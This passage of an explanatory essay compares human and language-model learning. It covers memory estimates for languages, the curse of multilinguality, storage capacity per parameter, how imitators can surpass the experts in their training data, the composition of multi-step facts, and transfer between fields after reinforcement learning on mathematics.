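| Sounds of each word | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a plausible range of 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of it is meaning, which is the least certain part of the estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a point in a 300-dimensional space and allowed one bit per dimension.

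A second language should take up much less memory than the first. An English speaker who learns French already knows what a dog is, and only has to attach the word *chien* to it. By Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation, matching 40,000 words to 40,000 familiar concepts takes about 554,000 bits. Adding their figures for sounds, word frequency and grammar brings the total to about a million bits, a twelfth of what the first language takes. This is a low estimate, because words in two languages often differ slightly in meaning.

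Even at the full 12.5 million bits each, 55 languages would take about 690 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi cite a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, based on people's performance in memory tests, that a person remembers about a billion bits in total. Estimates based on counting synapses are at least a thousand times higher. So a person probably has room for many more languages than anyone learns well.

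A child has to retain about 1,900 bits a day to store 12.5 million bits by the age of 18. At that pace, an adult could add a million-bit language in a year and a half, but learners of English keep improving for decades.

### Age and the rate of learning grammar

*A critical period for second language acquisition* (Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, 2018) examines how the rate of language learning changes with age, using results from 669,498 people who took an online grammar quiz. The quiz predicted people's native language from their answers and spread widely on social media.

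The rate is hard to infer from how well people end up speaking. Suppose that learning ability collapsed at 15 and that full mastery took ten years. Anyone who started after the age of 5 would then fall short, although a child of 6 learned just as fast as a child of 4. Hartshorne and colleagues separated the rate from the final result with a model in which

share of grammar learned = 1 − e^(−*L*)

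Here *L* is the learning rate multiplied by the amount of exposure, added up over the years since the person began learning. In the best-fitting version, the rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. Native speakers kept improving until about 30, though most of the gains came in the first 10 to 20 years. People who moved into an English-speaking setting had to start by age 10 to 12 to do as well as those who had grown up with English and another language.

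Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, repeated the analysis with more people and a more flexible model, and again found that the learning rate began to drop at 18, give or take a year. They describe the drop in the original result as about 50 percent. But *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022), a reanalysis of the original data, disputes that there is one sharp turning point for everyone. A continuous decline fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who moved early.

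If the rate of learning halved and stayed there, a person with more time could make up for it by studying twice as long. But if it keeps falling, extra centuries add very little. If, for example, the rate halved every ten years after the age of 18, all the learning a person did after that age, however long they lived, would equal only about 14 years at the childhood rate. The quiz results give some reason to worry that the rate does keep falling, because people who started late levelled off below native speakers even after 30 years of experience.

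This is some of the best evidence for the machinery explanation, but the cause may not lie in the brain. Hartshorne and colleagues note that many people start work or specialised study at 17 or 18, which leaves less opportunity to learn a language. The brain is also still maturing at that age. They rule out interference that builds up steadily as a child learns the first language, because it would have lowered the learning rate throughout childhood. If the reanalysis is right about a continuous decline, interference becomes a possible explanation again.

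Lack of practice could also explain much of the gap. A native speaker who hears English for eight hours a day has heard 87,600 hours by age 30, while the classroom learners in *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition "Defective"?* had received about 2,220 hours of instruction. Late learners still do well. In the same study, between 33 and 91 percent of adult learners scored within the range of native speakers, depending on the task. In Hartshorne and colleagues' data, even people who moved into an English-speaking setting in their late twenties eventually did better than seven-year-old native speakers.

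The quiz offers one direct comparison of breadth and depth. People who grew up with English and another language ended up slightly worse at English grammar than those who grew up with English alone. But they had probably also heard less English, and the model allows for this. The difference may be due to limited room in the brain for two languages, or only to limited time for learning them.

### The curse of multilinguality

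Researchers can tell these two kinds of competition apart in networks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how, in 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues described what became known as the *curse of multilinguality*. When they added languages to a network without making it larger, it at first got better at languages with little text, especially if a related language had plenty. As they added more, the languages began to compete for parameters, and the network got worse at those with the most text. A larger network could handle more languages.

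*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect much more precisely. It reports 774 training experiments, using text in more than 400 languages and networks with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. Some of the experiments compared networks trained on equal amounts of two languages with networks trained on one. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. But on average, two languages interfered with each other even when they shared a writing system, and interfered more when they didn't. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every language they were paired with.

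Longpre and colleagues then fitted a formula for the error a network makes when predicting text in each language:

error = constant + *A* × *K*^0.11 ÷ *N*^α + *B* × *K*^−0.04 ÷ *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of text in each language. The other letters are constants. The term with *N* is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with *D* is the error from having too little text. These two errors correspond roughly to the explanations based on limited machinery and limited learning time.

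If a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the network size and the amount of text per language the same, the parameter term grows by about 16 percent, because more languages share the same parameters. The text term shrinks by about 5 percent, because patterns learned from one language help with others. Whether the languages gain or lose overall depends on which was scarcer to begin with, parameters or text. This may be why, in the early experiments, training on many languages together helped those with little text and hurt those with plenty.

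The formula also shows how to add languages using the least compute, without making the model worse at any of them. Longpre and colleagues calculated this for four times as many languages, and the other rows repeat that fourfold increase.

| Languages | Parameters | Text per language | Total text | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | 1.4 times | 0.68 times | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
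| 16 times as many | 2.0 times | 0.47 times | 7.5 times | 15 times |
| 64 times as many | 2.7 times | 0.32 times | 21 times | 56 times |

A developer could instead train four separate networks, each covering a quarter of the languages. These would need four times as many parameters in total, and four times the text and computation. The single network saves most of the parameters but hardly any of the computation, because each training step takes more computation in a larger network. Covering more languages therefore takes little extra storage, but learning each new language still takes nearly all the computation.

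These results depend on equal amounts of text for every language, but real training collections contain far more English than Swahili. English also gains less from other languages than they gain from it, so it loses the most from mixed training.

Language models represent words and sentences as points in a space, with similar meanings close together. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of this space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would therefore take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. Real networks still got worse as the number of languages grew, by an amount that depended on the data, the computation and the method of testing. Some of the curse may therefore come from how developers train and test networks.

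### How many bits a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on artificial sets of facts and estimated that they could store two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a network of 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a network can only memorise them. They measured how much a trained network helped to compress the strings and estimated its capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised capacity only from 3.5 bits per parameter to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a different test, with random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.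 The number depends on the test, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

For a network with a trillion parameters, the figures work out as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Languages at 12.5 million bits each | People at a billion bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes | 64,000 | 800 |
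| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | 288,000 | 3,600 |

If Landauer's estimate is about right, such a network has room for everything that hundreds or thousands of specialists remember, including memories unrelated to their work. There is therefore no obvious reason why learning contract law would require it to lose what it has learned about cardiology.

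But even a network with a trillion parameters can run out of room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, and would have to see each fact 100 times. Training text also far exceeds what a network can memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. An expert's knowledge therefore competes for space with a vast amount of trivia. Developers can influence what a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored much more knowledge when each text began with the name of its source website, because they learned which sites were rich in facts.

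### Why storing facts is not the same as skill

The number of bits a network can store is a poor guide to how skilled it can become, because a skill may take far less space than the facts it replaces. For example, the rule for adding and carrying digits can be written in a few lines, and it replaces a table of sums for all trillion pairs of whole numbers below a million. At about 21 bits per sum, that table would need 21 trillion bits, ten times what a trillion-parameter network holds at two bits per parameter.

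Morris and colleagues saw networks move from memorising towards rules of this kind. Networks trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that applied to many passages. So limited capacity can improve a network's skill, and a broad collection of text may help because the network can't memorise it all.

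A skill can also take up very little space and still be slow to learn. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that English grammar takes about 700 bits, yet native speakers need around 30 years to master it fully, a rate of about one bit every two weeks. The 700 bits cover only how the words in a sentence group together, while the quiz behind the 30-year figure also tested things like tenses and prepositions. But even if the true number of bits were a hundred times higher, lack of room could not explain why learning takes so long. As with chess patterns, most of the time must go into finding the rules and practising them.

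### Whether breadth costs depth

When a network of fixed size learns more languages, it gets somewhat worse at each one. The loss is modest and shrinks as the network grows, though it doesn't disappear at any particular size. Longpre and colleagues tested networks of up to 8 billion parameters. If their formula still held at a trillion parameters, the error due to a shortage of parameters would be roughly a tenth of what it is at 8 billion. At that size, the amount of good text in each language would probably matter much more than competition between languages for parameters.

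No study has clearly found the same loss in people. The polyglots rated their own English as native, and the bilinguals' slightly lower scores could come from hearing less English. The interference in London taxi drivers mostly concerned places, and nobody has tested whether it grows with the number of cities a driver knows. If people do have such a loss, they cannot reduce it by adding parameters, as developers do with a network.

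Longpre and colleagues also compared two ways of training a network to specialize in one language. One network started with text in many languages before concentrating on one, and the other learned only that language from the start. The first was ahead initially, but the second overtook it after 144 to 283 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), depending on the language. The researchers offer no explanation, but something similar happens with people. Adults learn a new language faster than children for the first few months, perhaps because they can draw on the language they already know, but children later overtake them.

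## Models trained on the writing of many specialists

Pretraining usually gives a language model the writing of cardiologists, lawyers, chess players and many other specialists. Each of these people wrote about a few subjects, and the model learns to imitate all of them. This is about as close as machines come to a test of whether limited learning time or limited machinery keeps human expertise within one field, because one learner gets the material of every field and has enough time to go through it.

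The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a recent figure for the amount of material in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. For someone who reads eight hours a day all year round, or 2,920 hours a year, the calculation is:

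33 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 24.75 trillion words

24.75 trillion words ÷ 238 words a minute = 104 billion minutes, or 1.73 billion hours

1.73 billion hours ÷ 2,920 hours a year = about 590,000 years

That is nearly 10,000 lifetimes, if each includes 60 years of reading at this pace.

The figure is rough. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that its model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion under other developers' methods. Training collections also contain a lot of computer code and text in other languages. Some of the text has no human author, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports pretraining on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Experts probably wrote only a small part of the rest. But even if they wrote one word in a thousand, a person would need 590 years to read their share.

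Reading time therefore does not limit such a model. It is less clear how capable a model becomes by imitating so many specialists. It might become as good as the average specialist in each field, as good as the best one, or able to do things that none of them could.

### Better than the players it imitated

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define a model as transcending its sources when

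model's average score > highest average score of any one expert

where the experts are the people who produced its training data and everyone takes the same test. The comparison is with individuals, so a model can transcend its sources without doing anything that nobody else can do.

They tested the idea by training small networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network learned only from games by players below a certain rating. The training data included the written moves and the result, but not the board or the rules. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

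The improvement depends on how a network picks its moves. It gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called *temperature* determines how strongly it favors the most likely one. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a network at this temperature can never score higher than the best player, because its score is the average of all the players' scores. Near a temperature of zero, it nearly always plays the most likely move, in effect taking a majority vote among the players.

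Suppose players find the best move in some position 40 percent of the time and play each of six bad moves 10 percent of the time. A network that copies these proportions also finds the best move 40 percent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. But playing the most common move only removes mistakes that differ from player to player. If 60 percent of players make the same bad move, the second network always makes it.

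In the actual games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that random blunders explain most of the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players' moves varied less, which left less for a vote to correct. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. The network trained on 1000-rated players was still likely to lose more games than it won against Stockfish's weakest level.

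### A cardiologist, a lawyer and their imitator

Chess is a single field, so the result shows that an imitator can be better than its sources, but not that it can be broader. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to people who know different things. They describe three ways for a model to outdo everyone it learned from:

- *Skill denoising*: the experts write about the same things but make different mistakes, which cancel out, as in chess.
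- *Skill selection*: the experts know different things, and the model answers each question as the right expert would.
- *Skill generalization*: no expert knows the answer, but the model can work it out by combining what several of them know.

A model uses skill selection when it answers some questions about cryptography and others about international law. It needs skill generalization to judge whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, because a cryptographer and a lawyer each know only part of the answer.

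Selection is not automatic, since nobody tells the model who the experts are. It works only if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, A and B, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can outdo both only if

average over all questions of (*rA* − *rB*) × (*gA* − *gB*) > 0

Here *rA* and *rB* are A's and B's scores on a question, and *gA* and *gB* are the shares of the training text on that question that each of them wrote.

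For example, suppose a cardiologist and a lawyer each get 90 percent of questions right in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. Each scores 60 percent on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. Suppose also that each wrote 80 percent of the text in their own field and 20 percent in the other's. For heart questions, the cardiologist's accuracy minus the lawyer's, multiplied by the cardiologist's share of the text minus the lawyer's, is (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36. For contract questions both differences are negative, so the product is again 0.36. A model that copies the two writers in proportion to their shares of the text in each field gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent right.

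| Share of each field's text written by its own specialist | Average product | Model's score | Each specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 78% | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% | 60% |

A positive average product does not guarantee that the model outscores both experts. If the cardiologist knew as much about contracts as the lawyer does, she would score 90 percent. With the 80 percent shares, the average product would still be positive, at 0.18, but the model would score only 84 percent.

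The condition probably holds for cardiology and contract law, because few outsiders write about either at length. It is less likely to hold for diet or investment, where confident amateurs write a great deal.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas using a network of facts from Wikidata. They gave the people, places and other entities fictional names so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs based on their own mixtures of true and false beliefs.

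In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from 100 of these experts and answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts would give the right answer, while the other 80 would give many different wrong ones.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. A model trained on the experts' writing reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of all the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The content explanation predicts this coverage.

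To build *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used them to teach a single model. The student writes its own attempts and learns to give each possible next token the probability that the relevant teacher would give it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this largely avoids the loss of performance that often occurs when developers merge specialists' parameters directly or train one model on mixed tasks. So specialised skills can interfere with one another within a network, but the loss seems to depend heavily on the training method.

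### Questions that need two experts

Suppose one expert knows that Mira founded a certain company, and another knows that Mira was born in Oslo. Neither can say where the company's founder was born, but a model that learned from both has the information needed to answer.

To see whether models can answer such questions, Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts. Each two-step fact fell within one expert's area and was included so that the model could learn the two-step form. They then tested the model on questions whose two facts came from different experts.

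| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple patterns in the text | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Model writes out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain the failures. More two-step examples steadily raised its accuracy, but a narrow expert can supply only a limited number of them. Writing out the intermediate step helped far more, because it turns one problem of skill generalization into two problems of skill selection. Once the model has written "Mira", it only has to recall where Mira was born, which one of the experts knew.

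A model trained only on single facts may learn little about how to combine them. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers, friends and enemies. Small models recalled up to 97 percent of single facts but correctly answered only about 1 percent of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Making the model six times larger did not help.

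Karmim and colleagues then added two-step facts about some of the people to the pretraining text. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76 percent, but for everyone else it stayed at 1 or 2 percent. Sentences that named the friend did not help on their own, but sentences that left the name out, as the test questions did, helped a great deal. Like people in studies of transfer, the models improved almost only on what they had practised.

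The reason may lie in how a *transformer*, the usual design for language models, processes a question through a series of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower layers of a small transformer correctly identified the linking person or thing. But the upper layers had mostly learned to output facts that the lower layers had already found, so they could not use the link to look up another fact. Sending the intermediate result through the same layers again largely solved the problem.

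This remedy may not carry over to ordinary training. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that a standard looped transformer of this kind answered almost none of the two-step questions whose link had never appeared in a two-step example. Two versions of a new looped design answered nearly all of them, but only when they were trained to predict just the answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell.

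Models can struggle even when they don't have to recall anything. A November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* put all the facts in the question. It gave three people's birth years, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time at best, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text came first.

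These limits apply when a model answers immediately, and in practice models often don't have to. DeepSeek's models, for example, have two settings in which they write out their reasoning first. The experiments also used simpler text than real collections contain. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents that mention related facts together could teach models to combine them.

A model can learn about every field just by training on text that covers them all. To combine that knowledge reliably, though, it also seems to need examples of fields being combined, the chance to work step by step, or both.

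Two-step questions are also an easy case, because their wording identifies which facts to connect. A researcher who solves a medical problem with an engineering method first has to realise that the method is relevant. The chess-playing manager who never thinks of a sacrifice at work has the same difficulty. A model might likewise have the method and the problem in its parameters without connecting them. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs, and almost nothing may have been written about many of them.

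### What experts leave out of their writing

Even for a single field, an expert's writing may be a poor record of what the expert does. Chess is unusual because a game record contains the result and every move, including the blunders. A signed contract does not show which drafts the lawyer rejected or whether a clause later held up in court. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments. Experts also cannot put some of their skill into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and psychologists call such skill *tacit knowledge*.

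If these omissions are serious, a model might learn to produce work that looks expert without learning to notice when an approach is failing. It would be like a chess player who has the library of games from the chess calculations but lacks the masters' thousands of hours of practice.

Tacit skill may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because people reveal some of it in what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how tutors respond to young children's mistakes in mathematics. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 conversations with replies from both novice and expert tutors, and asked it to work out how the experts thought. They then had 456 people with no experience of tutoring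 mathematics reply to pupils' mistakes, with one of several guides or none.

| Guide given to novices | How far they scored below the experts (on a 10-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from the conversations | −0.09 |

Novices scored about as well as the experts when they used the guide that GPT-4o drew from the conversations. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations was no better than the one from the interviews, so the useful information came from the experts' behaviour. The guide from the interviews listed encouragement as one option among many, while the guide from the conversations made it a separate step. The experts evidently encouraged pupils more consistently than they indicated in the interviews.

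The improvement over the interview guide was mainly in how caring the replies sounded, with no clear difference in how useful they were. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, so its guide may partly have taught people to write replies that GPT-4o scores highly, although the findings held up with other models. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

The method also needs a record of the behaviour. Tutoring by text message and much programming leave a complete record, but a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on tissue leaves almost none. Where records are missing, training on more of the same kind of writing will not help much.

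### Demonstrations and grading criteria

Developers pay specialists to supply some of what is missing. Specialists write demonstrations, in which a lawyer, for instance, answers a question in full and explains the choices made. They also write *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. A rubric for a lease might give two points for stating who pays for repairs and deduct three for a clause that the courts would not enforce.

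Expert demonstrations can add little to the volume of training text. A lawyer who wrote 1,000 words an hour for 10,000 hours would produce 10 million words, less than one two-millionth of the text DeepSeek's largest model trained on. The value of demonstrations must come mainly from showing the model how an expert uses knowledge it already has, or from covering work that nobody writes about.

Developers can apply rubrics to any number of the model's own attempts. In reinforcement learning, this gives the model some of the feedback and failure that published writing leaves out. Developers don't need human graders for tasks that a program can check, such as code with tests. For other tasks, DeepSeek has its model grade attempts against rubrics and also trains it to grade better. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this requires only a small set of human judgments, whereas the older method needed a great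 many.

The saving matters because expert judgment is expensive compared with text from the web. Cho and colleagues also had experienced tutors rate replies, and paid undergraduates $30 for 20 replies and doctoral students $60 for 40, or $1.50 a reply. A million ratings at that price would cost $1.5 million, and senior doctors or lawyers would charge far more. The tutors agreed well on which replies were useful but less well on which sounded human, so even people who know the work grade some qualities less consistently than others.

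A model that grades its own attempts may also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. If the expert tutors had written a rubric from their interviews, encouragement might have earned a point or two on a long list, and training on that rubric would have done little to make a model encourage every pupil. Demonstrations partly avoid this problem because they can include habits the expert never thinks to mention.

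## Training a model on mathematics and testing it elsewhere

Teaching children chess or music barely improves their other abilities when the comparison group also does something new. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model by training it intensively in one field and testing it in others before and after. A copy of the model without this extra training is an almost perfect control, since it can't get bored or try harder when it receives attention.

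The practice is usually reinforcement learning on mathematics, because a program can easily check the answers.

### Practice in mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had improved little in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning had generally kept or gained more ability outside mathematics than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

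These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of a single 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

| Average score (%) | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
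| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores it reports average 51.0.)

Much of this apparent far transfer comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Another team later gave the same test to the same model without the mathematics training, and it scored 54.3. The 10.7 may therefore reflect how the first team posed the questions or read the answers.

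Huan and colleagues measure transfer as the average proportional gain on other tests, divided by the average proportional gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, transfer is about 80 percent across the science, coding, planning and medical tests, but it would be about 15 percent without the planning test.

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

The higher planning score comes from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT (a Google model with 12 billion parameters) on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection.

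| Score (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

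Both models improved on most of the mathematics tests. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, though some of the changes were under a point. Both became worse at following instructions, spotting false statements and refusing harmful requests.

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the same Qwen model had become slightly better at following instructions and spotting false statements. Transfer seems to depend on both the model and the details of the training run, so a result from one run is weak evidence about another.

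### Changing which strategies a model uses

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by dividing each answer into two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. Practice in mathematics makes the model more likely to pick strategies that solve mathematics problems, and this change carries over to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. Performance on those questions improves if the same strategies work on them, but gets worse if they require a strategy that training has made rare.

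Suppose two models each have four strategies for some task outside mathematics, and mathematics practice favours the first two.

| Strategy | Favoured by mathematics practice | Works on the other task | How often model 1 uses it at first | How often model 2 uses it at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| B | Yes | No | 20% | 20% |
| C | No | Yes | 10% | 50% |
| D | No | No | 50% | 10% |

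Before training, model 1 picks a working strategy 30 percent of the time and model 2 does so 70 percent of the time. In the theory's limiting case, only the favoured strategies survive, in their original proportions:

share of working strategies after training = A ÷ (A + B) = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

The same practice raises model 1's score by 20 points and lowers model 2's by 20. The real scores for planning and for common sense about time moved closer together in this way. The scores for graduate-level science moved apart, which is also consistent with the theory, because the two models may favour different strategies after the same practice.

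To look for such changes, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before training and another 16 after training. They then had another language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used only one of them.

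However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may have been new or just rare. A strategy that a model uses in 2 percent of its answers has about a 72 percent chance of being missing from a sample of 16. The theory can't be used to determine whether the strategies were new, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies. The comparison also covered only Qwen, so it doesn't show that different starting habits caused the split between Qwen and Gemma.

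Some losses had little to do with reasoning. On one tool-use question, the trained model made the correct request but failed because it then invented further conversation and repeated the request. A model can score lower because it has picked up a bad habit, even though it still has the underlying skill.

### Imitating a teacher

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma became worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on ten of them. But Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose to 63.0, compared with 33.1 after reinforcement learning. Imitating a strong model can be a quicker way to improve in one field than reinforcement learning, but with more harm to performance in others.

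In their theory, reinforcement learning keeps every strategy that solves the practice problems, while imitation keeps only the ones the teacher used. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference in wording. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed its use of many words irrelevant to the problem. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested component skills such as calculating, listing cases and recalling facts. Models trained by reinforcement learning remained fairly even across these skills, while imitation sharply improved a few and pushed others below their starting level.

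Having a teacher need not be harmful if the student learns from its own attempts, as in DeepSeek's method for combining specialist models. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. When the teacher and student came from the same original model, training on mathematics problems alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming. Problems the teacher could not solve were as useful as those it could, so the student was probably learning a way of working rather than particular answers.

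DeepSeek reported little interference between its specialists, but Li and colleagues found that each specialist teacher also influenced the student in the other teachers' fields. Changing the mix of teachers therefore improved some skills and worsened others.

### Four fields in every direction

Mathematics may be an unusual field to test, because practice in almost anything seems to improve performance in it. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, then tested it in all four. The logic problems involved characters who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the puzzles came in 36 types.

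| Field practised | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The gains are in percentage points. Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic scores. Yang and colleagues suspect the reason is that pretraining included a lot of mathematics but few problems like these logic and puzzle tasks, though they acknowledge that they did not separate this from other explanations.

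On the science test, which had four choices per question, the untrained copies scored between 8 and 11 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics practice raised the score only to 19.6 percent, still below guessing, so the apparent transfer may not have involved any science.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on one field after another, which tests whether gains accumulate across fields. A model trained only on science scored 38.3 percent in science. Training on mathematics afterwards lowered the science score to 25.4 percent, but a model trained on mathematics before science scored 40.8 percent.

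Earlier practice could also make a new field harder to learn. A model that practised logic after science and mathematics scored 63.8 percent in logic, while one that practised only logic scored 88.1 percent. When Yang and colleagues mixed the three fields together, the model scored 95.4 percent in logic and 40.0 percent in science, and only about two points lower in mathematics than a model that practised mathematics alone. Most of the interference therefore came from the order of practice rather than from a lack of capacity for all three fields. A developer can keep returning to each field during training, while a person who changes careers usually has to learn them in sequence.

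### From puzzles to difficult mathematics

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest claim for transfer between fields. The researchers further trained OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, only on four kinds of grid puzzle. They then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each.

| Training | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
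|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 3.2% | 36% |

The last column roughly measures what the model can solve if it gets many tries and someone can recognise a correct answer. This figure more than doubled, but the model remained unreliable. It gave about 48 correct answers in 3,200 attempts before puzzle training and about 102 afterwards.

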